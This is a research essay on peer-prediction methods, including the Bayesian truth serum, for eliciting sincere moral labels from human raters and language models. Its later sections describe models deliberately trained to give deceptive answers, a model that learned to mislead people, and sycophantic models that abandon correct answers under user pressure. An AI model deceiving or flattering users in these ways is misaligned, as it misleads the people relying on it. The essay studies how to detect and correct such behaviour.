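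The blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) supports the serum but questions whether it suits online reviews, where answers are sparse and people may be less rational than the theory requires. Its title points to another difficulty, pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks that hardly anyone else does. An abolitionist who predicts that only 5% of people will condemn slavery, and believes that its defenders predict 10%, would expect a score of −0.66 for honesty and +0.05 for hiding her view. The serum therefore rewards honesty from dissenters who think other people underestimate how common their view is, but not from those who think it is even rarer than other people believe. Where condemning slavery was dangerous, guaranteed anonymity would probably have helped both groups more than the serum.

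The team can also lose the abolitionists' answers after collecting honest labels, if it keeps only the majority answer for each case. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises a similar step in work that used the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers proposed automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions, but a test built on those data would measure how closely an algorithm matched the survey, which is a sociological fact. A team that pays extra for sincerity should keep the whole distribution of answers, and preferably some of the reasons behind them.

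### A model's own moral view

A human rater's sincere report matches her own judgment, but it is less clear what a language model's report should match. Mytsyk and colleagues define truthfulness for their training method, which treats many responses from one model to the same question as a group of reporters. They assume that training leaves the model with a belief about the answer, represented as a probability for each possible answer. Each response has a private signal drawn from those probabilities, and a response is truthful if it matches its signal. The researchers state that this belief is the model's own and may be incorrect.

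On this definition, sincere responses from the same model can contradict each other. If the model's probabilities for the lie in the dying-patient case are 70% for "wrong" and 30% for "not wrong", then about three in ten sincere responses will be "not wrong". We would call a person who answered this way undecided. The team might do better to treat the 70–30 split as the model's view than to count each response as a separate rater's.

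The model's belief also depends on the prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues' prompts give the model a role, such as a schoolteacher whose goal is to provide a factual response, and the role affects the probabilities. This does little harm when the question is about a plain fact, since a teacher and an engineer should give the same answer. But a model playing a hospice nurse may answer the dying-patient question differently from one playing an ethics professor, and both answers would be sincere by the definition. The team would have to decide which role, if any, gives the model's own view.

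Separating a model's beliefs from its sycophancy is harder. Mytsyk and colleagues define sycophancy as adapting an answer to what the user believes or prefers, and they assume that an honest part of the model's behaviour can be separated from a sycophantic part. That is plausible for factual questions, where a model may have learned the right answer but abandon it when a user objects. It may not hold for moral questions, because the training that makes a model agreeable may also have given it many of its moral views, leaving no earlier, more honest opinion to recover.

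The team could settle for a modest standard and require a model to give the same moral label whoever narrates the case. Mytsyk and colleagues note earlier research which found that models' judgments favor whoever narrates a moral dilemma. If a model labels the lie wrong when the patient's daughter tells the story and excusable when the doctor does, with the facts unchanged, its labels don't reflect a stable view of the case. Consistency across narrators would be a reasonable minimum for calling a label sincere, and the team can test for it without knowing whether the lie is wrong.

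## Experiments with human raters

In theory, a rater who wants the highest score from the Bayesian truth serum will answer sincerely. To test whether real people do, researchers need to know the honest answers, but the serum is meant for questions where nobody knows them. The clearest experiments therefore use questions unrelated to morality, for which the researchers know the honest answers, at least on average.

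### Claims to recognise things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names, terms and products they recognised. A third of the items were made up, which the participants didn't know. Anyone who claimed to recognise a made-up item was showing off, being careless or making an honest mistake.

In the first test, 133 people answered in university laboratories. Some would win $25 if their truth-serum scores were in the top third. The rest had the same one-in-three chance of winning by lottery, and the researchers simply asked them to be honest. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. In the second test, 117 students answered online and saw their payment after each item. The truth-serum group now earned an amount proportional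 to their scores, the comparison group earned a flat fee, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

| Payment | Invented items "recognised", first test | Invented items "recognised", second test | Real items recognised, first test | Real items recognised, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery or flat fee | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Lottery or flat fee, plus a bonus per item | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
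| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum, plus a bonus per item | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

These effects are large, especially where people had a reason to lie. The serum also had a larger effect on items that might make someone look educated, such as world leaders and scientific terms, than on drinks and film comedies. That is encouraging for moral labels, since people also like to appear morally good.

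In another test, the researchers paid 27 people according to their scores but did not mention honesty. They said only that earnings would depend on each person's own answers and those of earlier participants. The group claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but the figure fell as they saw what each answer paid. By the last quarter of the survey, it was lower than in the flat-fee group. This is the best evidence that the scores can change behaviour without any mention of honesty, although the sample was small.

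Weaver and Prelec also compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid according to the serum.

Their last experiment comes closest to a moral question. It asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were, presumably because they wouldn't have to pay. When it was hypothetical but came with truth-serum payments, 47% were in favour, close to the result of the binding vote. These percentages are rough because the average group had fewer than 30 people.

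The serum did not reduce some honest mistakes. Among people paid using the serum in the second test, 54% claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% claimed to recognise an invented third *Sister Act* film. The rates were about the same without the serum. These people were probably thinking of "interjection" and the two real films.

The scores also favour honesty only if enough other people are honest. In the first test, some participants earned a bonus per item and were not paid by the serum. Weaver and Prelec calculated how the serum would have scored their answers. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, and denying recognition +0.08, because exaggeration was even more common than the participants predicted. If most raters are already hiding an unpopular moral view, the serum could reward them for continuing to hide it.

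### Coins, dice and the threat of an algorithm

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports much larger tests on Mechanical Turk. In one, 3,854 people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails, but the control group reported 43%. The other group read that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, so the treatment removed a little over half of the shortfall.

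In a similar test with dice, 3,007 participants earned a cent for every point they claimed to have rolled. The serum again made the reports more honest, though the totals were still too high in every group. In a third test, 1,904 people chose how much they wanted to earn for a short quiz, from 10 cents to a dollar. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under the serum, but nobody knows what an honest price would have been.

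Frank and colleagues tested whether people had become more honest simply because they expected to earn more. They added control groups whose pay matched the serum groups' expected earnings, and these groups were no more honest than the ordinary controls.

The coin result is still odd, because the theory behind the serum gives people no reason to be honest about a coin. A rater can infer something about other people's moral views from her own, but nothing about their coin flips from hers. If everyone knows the coins are fair and reports honestly, everyone predicts 50% heads and about 50% of the reports are heads, so both answers score zero. A person who reports a tail as a head then gains a cent without lowering her score. People were probably more honest mainly because of the announcement, not the formula.

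Frank and colleagues accept that the improvement may reflect "nothing more than the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm". To test this, they showed one group in the dice experiment the current score beside each possible answer. This group reported the most honestly, but not significantly more so than people who had only read about the algorithm. In the quiz experiment, however, seeing the scores led more people to ask for a price of 80 cents.

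Everyone in these tests had the same temptation, to report more heads, higher rolls or a higher price. Frank and colleagues say it remains to be seen how the serum performs when people have opposing biases, such as Democrats and Republicans answering questions on a polarised issue. People also have opposing biases on many moral questions.

### Torture, tumours and other philosophical cases

Schoenegger, who proposed the serum for surveys about philosophical cases, argues that online participants earn most by finishing as many surveys as possible, so they have little reason to read a moral case carefully. He tested the serum on 402 people, about half of whom could earn a £1 bonus by scoring in the top third. The others received only the standard fee and a reminder to read carefully.

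Participants rated their agreement with a statement about each of seven cases. Two were plainly moral. One was about whether it is permissible to torture a terrorist who knows how to defuse a bomb, and the other was about whether a woman who can't control her rage because of a brain tumour is responsible for ramming her neighbour's car. A third case concerned virtue, and was about whether a skilled rollerblader who doesn't know she is good is being modest when she says she isn't. The other four concerned knowledge, freedom of choice, truth and determinism.

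On Schoenegger's main test, the Bayesian truth serum changed the pattern of answers in four cases, but in none of the three with moral content. In one of those three, about 68% of the control group and 70% of the serum group agreed at least somewhat that torturing a terrorist was permissible. The main test overstates the evidence because it treats the control group's percentages as free of sampling error. On a test that allows for chance variation in both groups, the groups differed only on the cases about knowledge and truth.

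It is hard to say whether any of these changes made the answers more honest. In one case, a man learns to change a lightbulb from the only reliable manual in a library full of fakes. Asked whether he knows how to change one, 5% of the control group chose "neither agree nor disagree", compared with 27% of the serum group. The serum may have made people admit they were unsure, or they may have chosen a safe answer because they knew an algorithm was assessing them. Schoenegger says he showed an effect of the instructions, not of the scoring rule.

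His serum group also had to predict other people's answers, while the control group didn't, so making predictions could have caused the changes. Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the experiment to test this in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. They randomly assigned 706 people in the UK to four groups.

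| Group | When participants predicted other people's answers | £1 bonus for the top third |
|---|---|---|
| Control | After answering all seven cases | No |
| Extra money | After answering all seven cases | Yes, for a "quality score" |
| Prediction | Alongside each case | No |
| Truth serum | Alongside each case | Yes, for truthfulness |

The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven cases. The modesty case narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a limit of 0.007. Schoenegger and Verheyen measured the size of each difference with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups answer identically and at most 1. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect. The average was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the original experiment, and the value for the torture case was 0.074.

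They treat this as a failed replication, but they designed the study to detect effects of about 0.1 and don't rule out smaller ones. They also found some differences between the other groups. For example, the serum group's answers about responsibility and determinism differed from the extra-money group's, and making predictions alongside the cases seemed to change answers about truth. They call this weak evidence, but it may be even weaker than that, because no two groups differed on any case when they used tests that allow for chance variation in both groups.

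Making predictions could still influence raters' moral labels. A rater who has to estimate how many people would condemn a lie may start to doubt her own verdict. Weaver and Prelec point out that, in theory, the team needs predictions from only a small random sample of raters. It could ask everyone else for labels alone.

The serum can't make people more honest if they are already honest, and an anonymous participant has little to lose by saying what she thinks about determinism, or even torture. A survey of health and happiness in *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) fits this explanation. Truth-serum payments had no effect on ordinary questions, where the data were already good. When the researchers added default answers to bias the responses, the payments reduced that bias on questions about well-being, because participants put in more effort, but not on questions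 about health.

### When people have something to hide

In *Does Truth Pay?*, a registered report, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 participants from six English-speaking countries to rate ten statements that people might be embarrassed to endorse, using a five-point scale. One was "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", and others concerned sexism and old age. The researchers expected the serum to make people admit to more of these views.

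Two groups could earn bonuses for truth-serum scores in the top half. One of them received its first bonus halfway through, because the researchers hoped this would build trust in the scoring. The control group earned only the basic fee. It also predicted other people's answers, so the prediction task can't explain any difference between the control group and the others.

| Group | Participants | Average total (10 to 50, higher means more agreement) |
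|---|---|---|
| Control | 295 | 25.0 |
| Truth serum | 289 | 23.1 |
| Truth serum with a payment halfway | 293 | 22.9 |

The serum groups agreed less with the undesirable statements. The gap was about two points over ten statements, or a fifth of a point each. This is 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.49. The effect was modest, but it was larger than chance would easily explain and in the wrong direction.

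Neville and Williams suggest that the serum may have backfired. Participants knew that somebody would scrutinise their answers to award a bonus, and they may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted. The bonus, at most £1, may also have been too small to make up for the discomfort of admitting an unpopular view. If this explanation is right, a moral labelling team that announced a truth-telling algorithm could get more socially acceptable answers, which would reflect the prevailing norm.

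The researchers also consider the more favourable explanation that they misjudged which answers were embarrassing. Most of the sample was under 45, and agreeing that younger people are usually more productive at work may have been the easy, conventional response. People who thought harder might have agreed less. But the serum groups did not consistently spend longer on the survey, so there is little evidence that they thought harder.

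The results for individual statements are consistent with both explanations. Only four of the ten statements showed a significant difference. Responses moved towards the supposedly respectable answer on three, about men's chances in the job market, doctors' time with sick older people, and younger workers' productivity. They moved the other way on the fourth, about discrimination against men. The four statements about whether some groups are inferior or should dominate others were the most plainly moral of the ten, and none of them showed a significant change.

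Weaver and Prelec could use their invented items to check honesty, but Neville and Williams had no independent way to tell which answers were honest. Neville and Williams's result is strong evidence that a truth-serum announcement can change answers to sensitive questions, and weaker evidence that it makes people less honest. A team collecting moral labels would also have no independent way to tell which answers were honest.

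### Do raters understand or trust the score?

Participants in these studies usually read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling and that a high score would earn them a bonus. The experimenters seldom explained the formula. Weaver and Prelec think an explanation could confuse people or encourage them to game the score. They think raters need to believe only that honesty pays on average, and that the payment has to be large enough to outweigh the raters' reasons for lying.

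Few of the experiments measured whether people believed that an algorithm could tell what they really thought. Neville and Williams asked what share of participants would receive a bonus, and 96% of the ordinary serum group answered correctly, as did 76% of the group paid halfway through. But someone can know that half the participants will get a bonus and still doubt the algorithm. The halfway payment was meant to reduce such doubts, but it had no detectable effect on the answers. Perhaps people already trusted the researchers, or perhaps the payment, which arrived within about 48 hours, came too late for them to learn from it.

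Immediate feedback seems to work better. In Weaver and Prelec's second test, people earned a bonus for each item they claimed to recognise, but the rate at which they claimed to recognise invented items gradually fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. Feedback could be harmful on moral questions, though. If a rater sees that "wrong" paid better than "not wrong" on the last ten cases, she learns which way other people lean and may start answering "wrong" for the money.

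The claim raters are asked to believe is also a problem, because the scores don't detect lies in individual answers. A sincere rater in the 10% state, for example, loses 1.21 points for condemning the lie to the dying patient. Total scores were more informative in Weaver and Prelec's second test, where a person's score had a correlation of −0.60 with her claims to recognise invented items. They suggest that dropping three participants with very low totals might improve the data. On moral questions, dropping low scorers could remove honest people whose views were rarer than expected.

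Schoenegger warns against making the announcement and skipping the scoring, even though the announcement may produce most of the effect. Doing so would deceive the participants, and if many researchers did it, people would stop believing the promise. He estimates that doing the scoring properly raises the cost of a survey by about 30%. For stigmatised behaviour, Weaver and Prelec think guaranteed anonymity may work better than even a large payment. Combining the two is difficult because researchers have to know what each person answered in order to pay her.

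### Paying for the norm on purpose

A team that wants to learn the prevailing norm can pay raters to identify it. In Krupka and Weber's method, respondents rate how appropriate an action is and are paid if they choose the most common rating. This removes the reward for a sincere minority opinion more thoroughly than paying raters to match one random peer does. In the dying-patient case, if the group of sincere raters is large and ties pay both sides, a rater is certain to be paid for answering "not wrong", whatever she thinks of the lie.

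That is no drawback when researchers want to measure the norm, but it is unclear how much the prize money adds. The tipping experiment in *When in Rome* can't show this, because its only unpaid question was about personal beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same question about the norm with and without a prize.

The wording of the question may well matter more than the prize money. Someone who disagrees with a norm loses nothing by reporting what other people expect, although a prize could still make her think harder about her answer.

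### Raters who ask a language model

Most of these experiments assume that raters produce their own answers, but a rater can now paste each case into a language model and submit the model's label. Software that looks for machine-written text cannot detect this, because a label such as "wrong" contains no prose to analyse.

Ordinary peer prediction would make the problem worse by rewarding raters who copy a model's answers. If a model labels half the cases in a batch "wrong" and two raters copy its answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism pays each of them 50 cents a case, the same as for agreeing on obvious cases. Honest raters in the running example earn 8 cents a case.

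Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt peer prediction to handle raters who rely on language models. They label some or all of the cases with language models, then measure how closely the raters' answers are related after accounting for the models' labels. The method needs no training data, and they prove guarantees for it under a model of cheating in which several workers rely on language models.

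A simplified version shows why this can work. The team sorts the cases by its own model's label and makes all comparisons within each pile. The two copiers give the same answer to every case in a pile, so they match as often on different cases as on the same one and earn nothing. Honest raters can still earn their 8 cents, provided the model's label doesn't reveal whether opinion on a case is in the 50% state or the 10% state. If it did, the raters' agreement would add no information to the model's label, and honest raters would earn nothing either.

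The simplified version fails if the copiers use a different model from the team's. If the two models disagree on one case in ten, whichever label the team's model gives, then within a pile the copiers match on 100% of cases and on 82% of comparisons across cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Each copier therefore earns 18 cents, more than twice the reward for honest work. The team would need labels from the models that raters use.

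Zhang and colleagues report that their own method was robust at detecting low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. Cheating may be harder to detect in moral labels than in most others. A rater who reads every case and sincerely agrees with the team's model each time would earn nothing in the simplified version, just like someone who copied the model's answers. Language models learn many of their moral views from what people commonly write, so honest raters with conventional opinions could easily look like cheats.

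## Language models as reporters

The team could also collect its labels from language models instead of human raters. The score then serves as a training reward, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If sincere answers have the highest expected score, training should move a model towards sincerity. The theorems so far don't guarantee this, because they concern reporters who work out which answers will score best, whereas a model in training only shifts towards answers that have already scored well.

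Researchers have built at least four systems on this idea. They tested all four on factual questions with answer keys, so they could check afterwards whether the scores had favoured the right answers. A team working with moral labels could not make that check, because it would have no answer key.

### One model's answer as a clue to another's

In the 2005 version of peer prediction, the team had to know the prior to work out what one rater's label implied about another's. A language model can do this step instead. It produces text by giving a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, so the team can calculate the probability it gives to any text, even a long one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a small model in this way to score the answers of larger ones.

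1. Several models, the reporters, answer the same question independently.
2. The team picks one reporter as the source and another as the target.
3. The small model, here called the scorer, reads the question, and the team records the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the target's exact answer.
4. The scorer reads the question again together with the source's answer, and the team records the new figure for the target's answer.
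5. The source's reward is the increase:

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The team repeats this for every pair of reporters, and for every scorer if there are several. The prompt describes the reporters as two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The scorer reads three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer, and fills in Bob's. The version without the source leaves Alice out.

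Suppose the reporters give one-word labels in the dying-patient case, and the scorer is given the two states of opinion. The scorer puts the chance that the target answers "wrong" at 30%, and at 43.3% after the source answers "wrong". If the target then answers "wrong", the source earns ln(0.433 ÷ 0.30) ≈ +0.37. If the target answers "not wrong", the source loses 0.21. A source that judges the lie wrong expects +0.04 for saying so and −0.05 for the opposite answer. Sincere reporters average 0.0175, the same mutual information as before. This is the 2005 method with a language model making the forecasts and without a term that the source can't affect.

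In the experiments, though, the reporters typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words, including their reasoning, and the scorer had to predict all of it. The reasoning therefore affects the score much more than the conclusion does. That could be useful for moral questions, since a verdict alone doesn't show the reporter's reasons. But two models could write similar paragraphs about honesty and comfort and reach opposite verdicts, and the difference in the last line would barely affect the score.

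Qiu and colleagues expect informed answers to earn more. They reason that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting a solver's answer.

### Reporters with different priors

The first of their two theorems assumes that all the reporters and scorers share a prior. The scorers also receive a reward, based on the logarithmic rule, for giving honest probabilities. Under these conditions, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. The proof relies on the same property of mutual information that Kong and Schoenebeck used.

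Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. Their second theorem lets every reporter and scorer have its own prior, provided that all these priors are independent draws from the same population. It also limits how far apart they can be. L₀ is the largest difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. I₀ limits how strongly one reporter's answer can count as evidence about another's. The number of reporters and the number of scorers must each be at least

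16 (I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε × ln[ (I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + A ÷ δ ]

where A is the number of possible answers. Then, with probability 1 − δ, no reporter can expect to gain more than ε by lying while the others are honest. The idea is that a lie designed to suit one scorer's beliefs won't pay against a large and varied group of them.

These numbers can be very large. In the dying-patient case, I₀ is about 0.37. If priors differ by at most a factor of two on how common an answer is, L₀ is 0.69. To be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the team would need about 670 reporters and 670 scorers. That guarantee is weak, since honest reporters earn only 0.0175 on average. Lowering the limit to 0.01 takes about 8,500 of each. Smaller groups may well be enough in practice, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But part of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would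 make the required numbers larger.

A reporter or scorer that considers some answer impossible makes L₀ infinite, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Qiu and colleagues suggest it would be enough for everyone to give each option at least a 1% chance, which seems reasonable for disputed moral questions. It is harder to make sure the scorers come from the same population as the reporters. If the reporters are models trained on text from several cultures, the scorers should represent those cultures in similar proportions.

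The experiments don't test this theorem closely. Most used a few reporters and a single scorer, which was often much smaller than the reporters and from a different model family.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size), on 50,000 deliberately deceptive answers, which reduced the model's accuracy.

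To repair the damaged model, the researchers needed examples of better and worse answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B acted as reporters, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The scorer was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller than each reporter. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and they trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

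The model regained most of its lost accuracy. The researchers also tried the more familiar approach of having a model judge score each answer from 1 to 10. Training on those scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This is an impressive result for such a small scorer, although it helped that three of the four reporters were honest. It is mainly evidence about sincerity, because the model could answer many of the questions correctly before the researchers trained it to deceive, and training with this method restored those answers. The same method made little difference to a model that had not been trained to deceive. A team could reasonably hope to use it on a model that hides its moral views, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would improve those views.

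### A weak scorer and a strong judge

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. The reporters in each test were copies of one model, some instructed to be honest and others to deceive. The judge's marks were worse than guessing when the model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked well when the reporters were more than 100 times larger than the scorer.

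They explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone doesn't need the informant. One who can't follow the case has to rely on the informant, whose honesty or dishonesty then matters much more to the verdict, so the difference between honest and dishonest informants' scores is larger. The researchers saw a similar pattern with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to.

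The size gap between scorer and reporter doesn't fully explain the results. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. When Mistral 7B scored copies of itself, the honest copy won on 53%, barely better than chance. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer reached 81% with much smaller reporters, and a 3-billion-parameter one reached only 44% with larger reporters.

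Peer prediction also loses its advantage if the team cares about correctness and can use a better judge. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Parameters in the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
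| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Still, the judge did better than peer prediction at every size from 1 billion parameters upwards, and peer prediction with the largest scorer tended to favour wrong answers.

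The choice of scorer matters a great deal. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. For moral labels, the team could do this only with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as cruelty for fun, and a scorer that did well on those might do badly on the case of the dying patient.

### Better in mathematics than in the humanities

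Another test compared the models' average scores with their accuracy in each subject. The reporters were three versions of Llama, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the scorer was Mistral 7B. The correlation was 0.50 overall but varied widely between fields.

| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics, all subjects | 0.66 |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
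| Physics | 0.75 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

High scores did not indicate accuracy in the humanities, and higher scores went with lower accuracy in general knowledge. The two broad categories contain 123 and 132 data points, which together presumably represent three models in each of 85 subjects. The narrower fields must have fewer, so their figures are less reliable.

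Qiu and colleagues describe the weak fields as knowledge-heavy or more subjective. The scores also tended to be better at exposing deception in science and mathematics, and here they make a more specific guess, that reporters' priors differ less in those fields. In terms of the second theorem, L₀ would then be smaller, and a smaller group would be enough.

If the guess is right and also explains the correlations with accuracy, moral labels are likely to be a problem, because reporters seem especially unlikely to share a prior on moral questions. In that case, the humanities figure seems a better guide for the team than the mathematics figure.

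Differing priors probably do not explain everything, though, because the worst result was in general knowledge, where people rarely start from deeply different beliefs. The form of the answers may also matter. One correct derivation in mathematics makes much of another predictable, whereas one person's remarks about a novel reveal less about what the next person will write. Moral arguments could fall anywhere between the two.

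### Sixty-four answers from one model

Qiu and colleagues compare answers from several reporters, but Mytsyk and colleagues need only one model. They ask it the same question 64 times and score the responses with the Bayesian truth serum as if each came from a different person. Each response contains an answer, "true" or "false", and a predicted percentage of "true" answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, makes responses more likely if they score above the group's average. When α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so responses with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

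The aim is to stop the model from giving in to users. Suppose a user insists that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 48 of the 64 responses agree and 16 disagree. If every response predicted 80% agreement, agreeing scores ln(0.75 ÷ 0.80) ≈ −0.06 on the information score and disagreeing scores ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20) ≈ +0.22, so training favours disagreement. But if every response predicted only 60% agreement, agreeing scores +0.22 and disagreeing −0.47, so training makes the model more compliant. The method works only if the predictions are fairly accurate, and the prediction score is meant to encourage that accuracy.

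Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, a response that ignores its own signal and repeats the user's view has a lower expected reward than an honest one. This result holds on average across questions, but not necessarily for each one. Suppose 90% of the model's honest answers to a question agree with the user, while the predicted share is close to 50%. Always agreeing then earns about 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honesty. If only 10% of the honest answers agree with the user, always agreeing earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. The researchers point out that the first case does little damage, because the model mostly shares the user's view anyway. They don't prove that training will make a model less compliant.

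For the experiment, they used ChatGPT to help write 1,000 true-or-false questions on topics such as science, world capitals and common myths, and added a user's mistaken or misleading opinion to each.

They trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 of the questions and held back 100 for the final test. They asked each test question with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Training reduced the share of answers that changed from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

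These are large changes, but they come from one training run and 100 questions. The same training did not reduce flips in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B under the ordinary prompt, though Qwen3-4B had less room to improve because it flipped only 10% of its answers before training. Flips fell by nine percentage points in Phi-3-mini, but this could be chance, and the researchers had used the answer key to choose which version of that model to test.

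Methods that train on correct answers did about as well with much less computing. One of them trains a model to give the correct answer whatever opinion the user states. After this training, 1% of answers still flipped, and the method used about an eightieth of the computing. A team working with moral labels has no correct answers to train on. It could perhaps record the model's verdict without pressure and train the model to give the same verdict under pressure, but Mytsyk and colleagues did not try this.

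### Which part of the score does the work

The researchers repeated the training with different parts of the score. The changes below are in percentage points, under the ordinary prompt.

| Reward | Change in flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equally weighted | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Both, with double weight on the information score | −14 | +12 |
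| Both, with double weight on the prediction score | −21 | +16 |
| Correct answers, using the key | −18 | +17 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model came to give nearly the same answer to everything. Under the prompt that also asks for a prediction, this looked like a success, because a model that always gives the same answer never flips. The problem was visible only in the model's accuracy, which had dropped to about 50%. A team checking moral labels for consistency would have no accuracy figure, so it should at least see whether the answers still vary between cases.

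The result for the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The prompt offers the model a reward for answers that are more common than expected, and this wording alone may discourage agreement. Alternatively, responses with accurate predictions may also tend to contain the answers that the information score favours. The first explanation recalls the experiments with coins and dice, in which announcing an algorithm seemed to matter more than its formula.

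They then replaced the truth serum with other mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Change in flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust version with a fixed total budget | 0 | −5 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what equilibrium theory would suggest. The robust version makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, while the original needs a large group and Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the premium for rarer answers explains the results. The two successful mechanisms reward an answer more when it is rare, relative either to the group's predictions or to the model's earlier answers. In this kind of training, responses compete with others in the same group, so an honest answer has to receive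 a higher reward than a compliant one, and it isn't enough for honesty to be an equilibrium.

The researchers offer this only as a conjecture and give another possible explanation. The robust version's scores are much noisier because it scores each response against one prediction and one other answer, while the truth serum uses all 64 responses.

The Philadelphia example suggests that the two explanations are connected. With 75% of responses agreeing and a prediction of 80%, the robust version gives an expected score of 0.75 for agreeing and 0.79 for disagreeing. The premium for the answer that is more common than predicted is therefore only 0.04, which is easily lost in the noise because the score for agreeing is either 1 or 0, depending on which response the team compares it with. Under Peer Truth Serum, with past answers split 80–20, the expected payments are 0.94 for agreeing and 1.25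 for disagreeing. The size of the premium relative to the noise may matter more than whether a premium exists.

### Reviewers and websites

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction without retraining the models. One model writes answers, and several others, built on different base models, review them as correct or incorrect. The system rewards the reviewers using Kong's determinant method. It splits a batch of answers into two halves, makes a table for each half counting how often two reviewers gave each combination of verdicts, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. If the two reviewers agree in each half that two answers are correct and two are incorrect, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 and the reward is 16. The system then adjusts each reviewer's probabilities towards verdicts that earn higher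 rewards.

Chen and colleagues report that accuracy rose by over 10% compared with existing methods on several sets of exam-style questions, and that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat one with 65 billion. In the last step, the system combines the reviews by majority vote and rewards the writer for matching the result. This would be a drawback for moral labels, because even if every reviewer honestly reported its view of the lie to the dying patient, the writer would learn only which view is more popular.

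Web pages can also be the reporters. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) treats them this way when a search engine uses a language model to summarise them. To score a page, the system drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into claims, so the page has no influence over the claims used to test it. A language model then records whether each page supports or contradicts each claim. The score follows Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with claims in place of cases. The system removes pages that score below a threshold and the model writes a new summary from the rest, so the reward for a page's author is visibility.

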